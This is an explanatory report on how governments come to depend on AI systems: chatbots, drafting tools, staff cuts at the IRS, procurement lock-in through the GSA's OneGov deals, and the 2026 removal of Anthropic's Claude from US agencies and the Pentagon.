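# Government overdependence on AI and the loss of human contact in public services

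## What governments use AI for, and when reliance becomes overdependence

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer questions from the public, to help officials draft and search documents, and to sort the cases that officials decide. A public body is overdependent on an AI system when it could not do its essential work acceptably without that system. Public bodies may lose the staff, skill and judgement they would need to work without AI, and citizens may lose the chance to deal with a person who understands their case. Both concerns predate AI. Governments spent decades moving work from counters and telephones to websites and automated rules, and much of the best evidence comes from that period.

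"AI" is a loose term in this field. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI system broadly in *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) separate AI into narrower categories. These range from hand-coded systems, whose rules people write, through models that learn from data (some readable by experts, some not) and general-purpose systems such as the language models behind chatbots, to "agentic" systems that carry out tasks. The distinction matters when weighing evidence, because 41% of the highly cited papers they reviewed drew conclusions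 more general than the system under study could support.

### Three kinds of use

GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot in the British government's smartphone app, answers the public's questions using some 80,000 pages of official guidance. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced the official launch on 14 May 2026, after a quiet release on 26 March in which more than 7,800 people asked more than 15,000 questions. The chatbot explains published guidance and is not meant to give advice.

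GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90%, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published content, and many of the failures are answers that cover only part of the question. Chat answers 88% of the questions that fall within its scope. If both figures describe the same questions, about 79 in every 100 questions within its scope get a fully accurate answer. Other governments are building similar services. South Korea plans to open a public AI service on 15 December 2026, with a chatbot for tax and official certificates, and the US Social Security Administration has put an automated agent on its telephone line.

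South Korea has one of the larger programmes for the second kind of use, drafting and searching. Its Ministry of the Interior and Safety built On-AI, a work platform that searches and summarises policy documents, drafts reports and writes meeting minutes. Nine central agencies had adopted it by 21 July 2026, according to the trade newspaper Electronic Times (강, 2026, *공공 업무플랫폼 '온AI' 확산 속도…삼성SDS·네이버, 47개 기관 놓고 경쟁*). By October, 25 had adopted it, and the ministry plans to reach 47 by the end of December, according to the daily Seoul Shinmun (강, 2026, *보고서·회의록 등 ‘AI 동료’ 활용 … 공직사회 업무 방식 확 달라졌다*). The same article describes an official who finished a set of meeting minutes and a draft report in ten minutes. It also quotes Lee Byung-dae, a professor of AI engineering, who says objective measures of the gain in efficiency are still lacking.

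In the third kind of use, AI helps handle individual cases. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* gives two examples. Sweden's Public Employment Service uses a tool called BÄR to predict a jobseeker's chance of finding work from their profile, and the prediction guides the decision about what support to offer that person. Brazil's tax courts use AI to organise their queue, by grouping similar appeals and sending each group to the same officers. Software can also act without an official, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, where an automated system sent out 470,000 incorrect debt notices that no person had verified. Robodebt matched data and averaged incomes by fixed rules, and the OECD notes that many people would not call it AI.

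The widest survey of government AI use is the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2025, which examined 200 uses in 11 functions of government. Most were in public services, the courts and civic participation, with few in policy evaluation, tax administration or civil service reform. Of the 200 uses, 31% aimed to make analytical work more productive and only 9% to automate mundane tasks. Many projects never got past the pilot stage. Language models were rare. In a separate European Commission register, 61 of 1,343 entries used generative AI, which produces text or images.

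These numbers come from examples the OECD gathered through desk research and its contacts with officials, and it warns against generalising from them. They also date from before GOV.UK Chat opened to the public and On-AI spread beyond a few agencies, so they probably understate the current use of language models.

### The case for adoption

Many public services routinely keep people waiting. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* reports that Britain's tax authority takes about 100,000 calls a day, its driver-licensing agency handles about 45,000 letters a day, and its environment department still runs more than 500 services on paper forms. A parent benefits from being able to find out at midnight what childcare the state will fund. *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology,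 says that the chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, could answer up to half of callers' questions, but gives no details of the research behind that figure. It adds that helplines will remain for those who need them, and that fewer simple calls will leave staff more time for complex cases. Staff will have that extra time only if departments don't cut their jobs as simple calls fall.

British ministers and officials can cite a saving of 26 minutes a day from using AI for office work. The figure comes from a trial in which 20,000 government employees in 12 organisations used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, from the end of September to the end of December 2024. It is based on users' own estimates, and nobody timed the work. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), a survey near the end of the trial asked users to choose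 a range for their average daily saving, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts took the midpoint of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the 7,115 replies. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving.

Respondents were probably keener on the tool than other licence holders. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas about a fifth of all licence holders did not use it in any given month. Self-estimates are also a weak guide to output, since a person can draft faster and then spend the time saved on corrections. The trial is decent evidence that many officials found the assistant useful, since 82% would not want to go back to working without it, but it is rather poor evidence of how much more work got done.

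The OECD argues more broadly that failing to adopt AI is also risky. It lists "risks of inaction" as one of five types of risk in government AI, alongside ethical failures, operational failures, the exclusion of people without digital access, and public resistance. A government that waits forgoes savings and better services, falls further behind private firms, and may lack the knowledge to regulate a technology it has never used. In Global Government Forum's *OECD urges governments to take ‘high-benefit, low-risk’ approach to AI* (2025), Elsa Pilichowski, the OECD's director for public governance, names over-reliance as a key risk to public trust, but warns that slow adoption would erode trust further by prolonging services that are unfit for purpose. The objection to overdependence therefore has to be narrower than an objection to AI in government.

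### Reliance, overdependence and human contact

A public body relies on an AI system when its staff use it routinely and would have to work differently without it. This is not a problem in itself, as offices rely on email in the same way. Reliance is distinguished from overdependence by the body's unaided capacity, meaning the share of incoming work that its present staff could handle with the AI switched off. The definition counts only present staff because, if the system stopped, the body could not draw on caseworkers who had retired or skills that recruits had never learned.

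The OECD mostly uses "over-reliance" to mean automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine failed to flag. An official who trusts a wrong answer passes the error on, and a system that serves a whole country can repeat it thousands of times. The OECD also says that over-reliance can widen digital divides and weaken trust in government, and it cites research suggesting that people who lean on AI may think less independently. Governments seem to give over-reliance somewhat less attention than they give to data protection, transparency and misuse. Automation bias is a separate problem from being unable to cope without AI, and an office can have either one without the other. For example, an office might check every output carefully but have too few trained people to take over if the system failed.

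Much of this work belongs to frontline officials, such as caseworkers, call handlers and social workers, who deal directly with citizens. They have discretion to decide how a rule applies to a particular case. Rystrøm and colleagues describe how even hand-coded systems shift this discretion to the software's designers, who decide in advance what the official used to decide case by case.

Human contact means dealing, in person or by telephone, with an official who can understand the case and act on it. A call handler who can only read out a web page does not meet this definition, and neither does a chatbot, however fluent. Some people in the GOV.UK Chat pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who had access to their personal information, which Chat does not offer. The Government Digital Service says it is working on a way to pass such users to the right person in a department.

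### What a body can depend on

Governments can depend on a single company, on AI from any supplier, or on digital systems in general. These kinds of dependence need quite different remedies, but public debate often treats them as one problem.

Dependence on one company becomes supplier lock-in when switching to another is slow or costly. GOV.UK Chat seems to have avoided the worst of this. It first ran on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Anthropic's Claude, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, and its builders designed it to take new models as they appear. In South Korea, Samsung SDS and Naver Cloud are competing to supply On-AI to the 47 agencies. Korean officials can also use a domestic model, Solar Pro 4, on a shared government network, according to The Korea Times' *Upstage's Solar Pro 4 becomes available to civil servants on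 gov't network* (2026). The Pentagon's removal of Claude raised the question of lock-in for military work.

Being able to switch suppliers does not make an office less dependent on AI itself. GOV.UK Chat would still need a language model even if it changed models every month. National control does not remove this dependence either. CNA's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* reports that President Lee Jae Myung defended the service by arguing that Koreans should manage their own data. His argument addresses concerns about foreign companies and leaks, but a ministry whose staff could no longer draft a legal opinion without a Korean model would be just as overdependent as one that needed an American model.

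Governments have depended on digital systems for longer, and more heavily, than on AI. In December 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was restoring its online benefit services after a cyber-attack. Its *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* told claimants that regular payments would continue, that telephone staff would deal with urgent cases, and that people of working age could go to their local Jobcentre. Claims that people could not make online could be backdated where appropriate. The incident did not involve AI, but it is a fair example of a fallback, a prepared way to keep a service running when its usual system is unavailable, and this fallback depended on having telephone staff and local offices.

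### A practical test

One test of a public body's dependence on AI is how much of its work it could do without AI, how well, and for how long. An imaginary benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week and clears them all with AI help. Without AI, the same caseworkers clear 700, or 70% of the claims. Hardly anyone outside the office would notice for a few days. After four weeks, 1,200 claims would be waiting, more than a full week's intake, and some claimants would have missed rent. The office might clear 900 claims a week by skipping checks, but it would then fail the test on quality.

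What counts as acceptable depends on the work. A month's delay is a nuisance when someone is waiting for a parking permit, but a failure of the state when they are waiting for a subsistence payment. An office can also do badly on the test for reasons unconnected with AI, such as an existing staff shortage, so the useful comparison is with the same office before it adopted the system.

On this test the current examples look mild. If the 26 minutes saved in the Copilot trial are accurate and every official turned them into extra output, they would amount to about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, so losing the tool would slow work but not stop it. In the survey, 63% of users believed their productivity would fall without Copilot, a sign of reliance, and some already worried about depending on AI for critical thinking. On-AI may not have reached even that stage everywhere. Average weekly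 access was about 40% at the ministry in charge of it, according to 이데일리's *‘공무원 AI’ 확산 속도 내지만…주무부처 접속률 40%* (2026), a report in a Korean business daily. If GOV.UK Chat shut down, its users would still have the guidance pages and the helplines. They would become more dependent on Chat if departments cut the helplines because it was handling the easy calls, even if the software stayed the same.

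## How an office comes to need its AI

Offices usually come to depend on an AI system without deciding to, through a series of smaller decisions that mostly seem sensible at the time. The evidence covers parts of this process, but not the whole of it in any one office. This is partly because governments seldom publish updates on the AI projects they announce, according to the OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*.

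### From saving time to needing the tool

At first, the tool lets officials finish a case in half an hour instead of an hour, and nothing else about the office changes. If the tool disappeared, officials would go back to the old pace.

Managers could then use the time saved to let staff spend longer on difficult cases. But a finance ministry wants savings it can count, so managers may instead leave posts empty when people retire, or give each official more cases.

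Next, the office rebuilds its work around the tool. Designers drop a form that a person could read and build a data feed that only the software uses, and ministers promise decisions in two days because the software makes that possible. In Peru, the Amauta Pro system drafts court orders that protect victims of domestic violence. The OECD reports that the system cut drafting time from three hours to 40 seconds, a clear gain for people in danger. But if the courts came to plan their days around 40-second drafts, a clerk who had to go back to the old method would finish fewer than three orders in an eight-hour day.

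After that the manual procedures lapse, usually without anyone deciding that they should. A rule changes and nobody updates the old instructions. The last person who taught newcomers to do the job by hand retires. Officials' skills may fade as well. Abandoning the tool then becomes more expensive each year, because the office would have to recruit and train people, rewrite its forms and relax its deadlines while still paying for the existing system.

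An office usually becomes overdependent on AI when managers cut posts or raise caseloads, because it then has too few staff to do the work without the AI. Those managers and the ministers who set their budgets are responsible for that decision. They tend to see it as being about staffing, so they may never ask what the office could do if the AI were switched off.

A public body can also become overdependent without cutting jobs, if it uses AI for work it never did by hand. After Hurricane Ian in 2022, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used AI to assess damaged buildings, which reduced the number needing human review from over 1 million to 77,000, according to the OECD. The agency had a picture of the damage within 72 hours. If it based its relief plans on having that picture every time, those plans would make it dependent on the AI, and it would have no earlier way of working to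 fall back on.

### Unaided capacity in numbers

Four numbers are enough for a rough estimate of an office's unaided capacity:

unaided capacity = N × m × s / D

N is the number of officials, m is the number of cases each once handled unaided per day, and s is the share of that skill they have kept, where 1 means all of it. D is the number of new cases per day.

A hypothetical office receives 1,000 cases a day and needs 100 officials, who clear 10 each. AI doubles their output to 20 each. The office could now manage with 50 officials, but it keeps 60 to be safe, and they can clear 1,200 cases a day. If the AI then stops working and the officials have kept all their skill, they clear 600 cases a day, or 60% of what arrives. The backlog grows by 400 cases a day and reaches 12,000 after 30 working days. Once the AI returns, the office can clear 200 more cases a day than it receives, so it needs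 another 60 working days to catch up.

Lost skill makes this worse. If s is 0.8, the same 60 officials clear only 480 cases a day. The backlog reaches 15,600 cases, and clearing it takes 78 working days after the AI comes back.

The number of posts matters more than it first appears to, as the table shows for a 30-day stoppage.

| Officials | Skill kept (s) | Cases cleared a day without AI | Backlog after 30 working days | Working days to clear it once AI returns |
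|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 1 | 800 | 6,000 | 10 |
| 60 | 1 | 600 | 12,000 | 60 |
| 60 | 0.8 | 480 | 15,600 | 78 |
| 55 | 1 | 550 | 13,500 | 135 |
| 50 | 1 | 500 | 15,000 | never |

Cutting staff from 60 officials to 55 adds only 1,500 cases to the backlog but more than doubles the recovery time, because it halves the office's spare capacity when the AI is running. With 50 officials, the office has no spare capacity, but it would look adequately staffed on an ordinary day because it clears all 1,000 cases that arrive.

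Raising caseloads has the same effect as cutting posts. If the office kept all 100 officials but took on about 1,667 cases a day, its unaided capacity would also be 60%.

The formula is rough. It leaves out overtime, borrowed staff and skipped checks, all of which would help for a while. It also overstates how well an office that has rebuilt its forms would cope without the tool, because officials can't work at their old rate on files that only the software can read. The hardest number to find is s, because an office would have to switch the tool off to measure it.

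### Do governments cut staff when AI arrives?

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, lost 27% of its workforce in 2025, according to RegFollower's summary of the annual report by the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent watchdog within the agency. Much of the loss came early. Hussein (2025) reported in June that the workforce had shrunk from 102,113 to 75,702 in a year. Chen (2026) puts the 2025 loss slightly higher, at 31,000 people or 28%, in *The Trump administration’s IRS cuts undermined filing season performance*, an analysis for the Brookings Institution.

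More than 20,000 IRS employees accepted offers to resign and keep their pay for a time, and thousands of recent recruits resigned while the administration was trying to dismiss them. AI did not cause these cuts, but officials then named it as a way to fill the gap. The Tax Policy Center's *What Are The Trump Administration’s Intentions For The IRS’s Modernization?* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, asked about a proposed $2.4 billion cut to the agency's budget, told a congressional committee that the IRS planned to improve collections with AI. In Government Executive's *Trump administration hopes AI can mitigate staffing losses, federal CIO says* (2025), Gregory Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said the administration was "100%" looking to AI to make up for lost employees. More than 148,000 had left across the government. FOX 5 NY's *IRS to roll out Salesforce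 AI agents following workforce reduction* (2025) reports that in November the IRS was preparing to put AI agents into its appeals office, its legal office and its taxpayer advocate service.

The technology did not make up for the lost staff in time. Chen reports that in the 2026 filing season the agency answered 56% of the calls routed to its staff, down from 70% a year earlier, and that the average wait rose from 8 minutes to 14. A project to digitise paper returns was running late. The IT division, which had lost 29% of its own staff, was also late in finishing system updates, which delayed the processing of paper returns until mid-February. Staffing may not explain all of the decline, since the agency also had to apply complex new tax laws that season.

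The agency's attempt to recover shows how slowly an office can raise N. It began hiring again in August 2025, seven months after the cuts started. By 1 January it had brought in 66% of the 3,500 people it wanted for correspondence, but only 3% of the 1,900 it wanted for processing returns. It then moved about 1,200 IT and human resources employees into taxpayer services against their will, and hundreds of them failed their first certification exams. An office that loses its AI would face the same difficulty, because it can't hire trained people as fast as a system fails.

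British ministers are aiming for savings before most officials have tools that could replace anyone. They have promised to cut the government's running costs by 15% by the end of the decade. They have no official target for job cuts, though the chancellor has suggested that 10,000 posts could go. For *Adopt, Innovate, Transform*, Otto and Donaghy (2026) surveyed 2,067 members of the FDA, a union for public-service managers and professionals. The union supported the research, which the Fabian Society published. Nine-tenths of those who had come across AI at work mentioned only basic, personal uses, but one respondent had helped to automate a process that once needed more than 100 staff.

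Otto and Donaghy warn that if governments cut posts before the automation works, routine tasks overwhelm the remaining staff, who also lose the knowledge of the colleagues who left. Productivity tends to dip before it rises, so in the short term a government can't have lower costs, better quality and a full range of services at the same time. They recommend accepting higher costs first and making savings once the systems are stable. A union has an obvious interest in that advice, and the survey asked about attitudes and experience but didn't count lost posts. Still, events at the IRS support the warning.

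Their advice would protect a service while its AI was running, but not if the AI stopped. The invented office followed it, cutting posts only after the tool had doubled output, and its capacity without the tool still fell to 60%. A careful, well-timed cut can create more dependence than a botched one because it gives managers no immediate reason to hire people back.

Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, studied employment records from US federal agencies between 2019 and 2024. They gave each occupation a fixed score for how far AI could in principle do or assist with its tasks, then averaged the scores across each agency's staff. When an agency's average rose by one standard deviation more in a quarter, the share of its staff in routine jobs fell by 1.42 percentage points and the share in expert jobs rose by 1.50. They took this as a sign that agencies change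 the kinds of staff they employ rather than simply cutting staff.

The study can't show what AI did to those jobs. Because the scores never change, an agency's average changes only when its mix of occupations does, whether or not anyone there uses AI. So the regressions compare two descriptions of the same staffing changes. Pieroni and Rossello Roig state that they measure exposure, not use, and that their results are not causal. The figures are also shares, so they don't show how many posts an agency gained or lost.

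The best-documented staff cuts are ones that governments made for other reasons and later hoped to cover with AI. There is much less evidence of large cuts made because a tool had already taken over the work. The difference affects the remedy. When a working tool has replaced people, the danger is that it will fail later, and the office can prepare for that. If the people left first, the public feels the loss at once, and withdrawing the AI would not bring them back. If the tools later improve enough to handle the work at the lower staffing level, the agency will be overdependent on them as soon as they do.

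### Cheap to start, costly to leave

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, began offering chatbots at nominal prices through a programme called OneGov. ChatGPT cost $1 per agency, according to GSA (2025), and Google's Gemini cost $0.47. By the GSA's own count, the programme's AI deals had given roughly 3.5 million federal employees access by September 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many used the tools.

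A cheap trial lets an agency find out whether a tool is any good before it commits to a long purchase, which was the GSA's stated reason for the deals. But switching tools can be difficult when the trial ends. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, calls the problem behavioural lock-in. An agency may be technically free to change chatbots, but its staff have built projects and routines around the one they know, so moving means undoing months of habit as well as paying for the new licence. Tillipman argues that agencies should settle the later price and their exit terms before adoption, while they can still turn the deal down.

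Tillipman's concern has a precedent in ordinary software. After a series of cyber-attacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft offered federal agencies a free trial of a security upgrade. ProPublica reports that switching to a competitor after the trial would have been slow and expensive, so agencies had little choice but to pay higher subscription fees. Microsoft says its only aim was to meet an urgent government request for better security.

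The new AI prices have been fairly moderate so far. From October 2026, agencies could buy ChatGPT at half the usual price for 27 months, paying for what they used, with no minimum order. Anthropic then offered a 40% discount on Claude on similar terms, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). In November, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported that Google had extended its Gemini offer again. The government evidently still has some bargaining power, probably because several companies want its business.

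An agency that pays by use pays more for every extra case its staff put through the tool, so its bill grows with its reliance. Analysts quoted by Wilkinson say such costs are hard to predict. The GSA official in charge of IT products said prices would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. Even USAi, the government's own platform for trying out different companies' models, is no longer free. Agencies now pay a platform fee plus usage costs, according to FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*.

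Workplace AI tools usually cost $30 to $100 per user per month, according to the OECD. At $30 a month, licences for all 3.5 million employees with access would cost roughly $1.26 billion a year. Agencies would not need that many licences and would expect a discount, but the total is far more than a dollar per agency.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shows the clearest sign of lock-in to date. It gave Claude to its workforce in December 2025. The following October, with the $1 deal about to end, it announced it would buy Claude without a competition because, it said, no other tool could meet its needs. Those needs included chat, drafting and summarising, which most chatbots can do. In FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, Tillipman reads the notice as an apparent admission that the department depends on Claude.

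HHS replied that the contract would last only six months and would maintain "vital" AI services while it arranged a longer-term one. But the department had managed without Claude earlier in the year, when it switched the tool off under a government-wide ban that followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A judge later blocked the ban. David Timm, a lawyer quoted in FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*, says HHS was able to "muddle through", presumably with other models. So HHS seems able to change supplier but reluctant to do so. This doesn't show whether it could manage with no AI at all.

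Lock-in is harder to escape when a government has few technical staff of its own. The OECD describes a vicious circle in which public bodies that buy in too much expertise can no longer judge what suppliers are selling or what a fair price would be, and so have to buy in more. According to British government figures cited by the OECD, a contractor costs three to four times as much as an employee.

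### How AI differs from electricity and computers

States already depend on electricity and computers, and few people think governments should keep enough clerks to run a tax system on paper. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to all dependence on technology, and it applies to many uses of AI. If a chatbot only helps an official find the right page of guidance, losing it is much like losing a search engine.

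The comparison with electricity weakens when the tool supplies judgement. In a power cut, a benefits officer can't open a claimant's file but still knows how to decide whether the claimant is too ill to work. If an AI system has been making that assessment for years while officials approved its answers, the office loses both the file and much of its ability to decide when the system stops working. A generator can supply the same electricity, but a replacement AI system may decide borderline cases differently, and somebody has to know enough to notice the difference.

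A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can also change how the model behaves, by retraining it or altering what it refuses to do. It could, for example, make the model treat one group of claimants more strictly than another. A power company can raise its prices or cut off a customer, but it has no comparable control over an office's decisions. Tillipman argues that although an OpenAI contract appears to permit broad government use, the company's control of the servers and safety systems may in practice limit the government more than the written restrictions Anthropic had sought.

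Suppliers of conventional software issue updates too, and Robodebt showed that fixed rules can do great harm without any machine judgement. But an agency with access to a rule-based program can read the rule and trace a bad decision back to it. A language model has no such rule to read, so a change in its behaviour may go unnoticed until many people have received different answers. An agency can prevent unannounced changes by running a fixed copy of a model on its own machines, but it would still need officials who could decide cases themselves if that copy failed or turned out to have been wrong all along.

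## What happens when an AI system is withdrawn or fails

The fullest record of a government giving up an AI system comes from the United States, where federal agencies spent much of 2026 removing Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When talks failed, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the military.

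### Seven months of removal

On 27 February, Trump ordered the U.S. government to stop using Anthropic's AI system, Claude. Agencies were to stop immediately, but the Pentagon and similar agencies had six months to phase it out, according to Ma (2026), in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order, so the military began removing Claude while using it in a war.

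Several civilian departments switched within days. About 100 Treasury engineers had been writing code with Anthropic's tools, and a spokesman told FedScoop that they had moved easily to products from OpenAI and Google (*NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*). The Office of Personnel Management had only begun testing Claude and expected no effect on its work. At the State Department, thousands of staff use an internal chatbot called StateChat to summarise, draft and translate. The department moved it from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). StateChat kept working, but its model's training data now ended in May 2024 instead of June 2025.

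These positive accounts come mostly from spokespeople in the first days after a presidential order, when no department had much reason to complain. HHS cut off its main access to Claude at once and pointed staff to ChatGPT and Gemini. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, kept Claude a little longer on its own platform, Elsa, while making Gemini the platform's main model. In NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*, however, an FDA reviewer says there was no substitute for Claude in serious scientific work, and that the ban would "wipe out 18 months of efforts" to get colleagues using AI. This is one anonymous employee's opinion, given before anyone had used the replacements for long.

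The Pentagon took much longer, and its deadline moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. On 6 March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September. She allowed exemptions only for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that she reissued the memo on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days. The new deadline was 29 September. The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May.

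In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who serves as the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90% of the work had moved, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). On 5 October, just over seven months after the order, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but it didn't give the date it stopped.

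Meanwhile, court rulings were changing what agencies had to do. On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended both the government-wide ban and the Pentagon's designation, according to AP's *Federal judge temporarily blocks the Pentagon from branding AI firm Anthropic* (2026). On 27 August she made her ruling permanent, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for protected speech, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different law, according to AP's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's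 *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

The rulings allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude but let the rest of the government use it. After the first ruling, the GSA put Anthropic's models back on its purchasing list and its shared AI platform. An agency that had removed all the models in the first week could therefore be allowed to restore them in the fifth. This gave officials a sensible reason to remove them slowly, as some did.

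### Why changing the model was the quick part

The military mostly used Claude to read and summarise large volumes of intelligence for analysts. The model ran on top of existing software and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The same article quotes a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on secure military networks, as saying that swapping one model for another is simple. Most of the work of replacing Claude lay in what people had built around it.

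The main example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs and the Pentagon uses as its primary platform for organising intelligence. Analysts use Maven to find and arrange satellite images and drone footage. According to the BBC's sources, this material then went to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Palantir's engineers had also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks). Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report, says Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. A prompt that works well with one model can produce quite different results with another, so engineers have to retest each workflow even when the new model is just as good.

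Before the ban began, people familiar with the dispute told Defense One that operators would also have to rearrange the data they fed into the models, work out again how to share it in real time with intelligence agencies that used Claude too, and check that the replacements behaved as the military expected (*It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools*, 2026).

Security approval adds another delay, because any new model on a classified network has to pass strict reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, estimated in the Reuters report that certification could take 12 to 18 months where a new system replaced an existing one. The Pentagon evidently took less time, probably in part because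 it already had contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI and senior officials badly wanted the change.

Users' habits may be the hardest thing to transfer to a new model. People who use one model for months learn which requests it handles badly and which answers need a second look. Kahn worries that operators will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones, and so will miss more errors than before for a time. The most skilled users have the most to relearn. The FDA had spent a year teaching its reviewers to write prompts, and part of that training would presumably carry over to Gemini, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

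Some staff did not want to stop using Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with it, and the chief information officer of another agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. Developers stood to lose the automated agents they had built to search large collections of data. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the seven months was spent on engineering and how much on waiting to see whether the order would last.

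Officials also had to find out where Claude was being used. Before the ban, the Pentagon was reportedly asking its commands how much they used it. Contractors had a similar problem, because a software company may buy part of its product from a firm that relies on Claude, and the final customer may not know. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 AI inventories of 20 civilian agencies and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which is almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's inventory didn't mention Claude, although about 100 of its engineers were using Anthropic's products.

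One official's complaint suggests how much these connections matter. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to Gemini on GenAI.mil, its general AI portal, on 31 August. In the September article, an official says that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home does the work of four hours on government systems. The official says this is because the portal can't reach an inbox or run agents. The twelvefold difference is one person's guess, but it has little to do with which company's model is better.

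### Was Claude still in Maven in September?

Michael and the BBC's sources disagree about when the most important system moved off Claude. On 10 September Michael said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources, who include former defence officials and contractors, said that in the week before its 5 October statement the Pentagon was still using Claude for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. They described Claude as part of Maven. Kahn, too, took the October date as a sign of how painful Claude had been to remove.

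The accounts can be partly reconciled. Michael conceded that about a tenth of the work hadn't moved by 10 September, so some use later that month fits his account. The BBC's sources place Claude in Maven and say the Pentagon was using Claude in the last week, but the report doesn't state outright that this recent use was through Maven. Practice may also have differed between the services. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, by Rozouvan and Barton, reports that a Marine Corps colonel said as early as 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven. Palantir may also have changed Maven's standard model while some units kept older workflows running.

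Neither side is neutral. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and was defending the ban while a court considered it, so it helped his case to say the switch was quick and painless. He also said that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude, but he gave no test results. Several of the BBC's sources were anonymous, and people who had worked closely on the Pentagon's AI may have been attached to the old tool. Michael's account is possible, but the timing is rather tight. The replacements were being tested in June, so they would have had to go from trials to full use in Maven within a few weeks for the switch to have happened "months" before 10 September.

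The Pentagon may not have "ceased" all use of Claude. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon used Claude at all. He said it did not use Claude for "sort of war activities", for its supply chain, or for the things Anthropic refused to allow, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer did not rule out other uses. The safest reading is that most classified work had moved by early September, that some use of Claude lasted until about the end of the month, and that the date for Maven is unsettled.

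### Evidence of lock-in

The evidence of supplier lock-in is strong. The Pentagon had power, money, a direct order from the president and three willing competitors, yet it still needed about seven months to replace Claude. Before the ban, an official admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Michael, who had reason to play down the difficulty, said it was a mistake to rely on a single model, whichever company made it.

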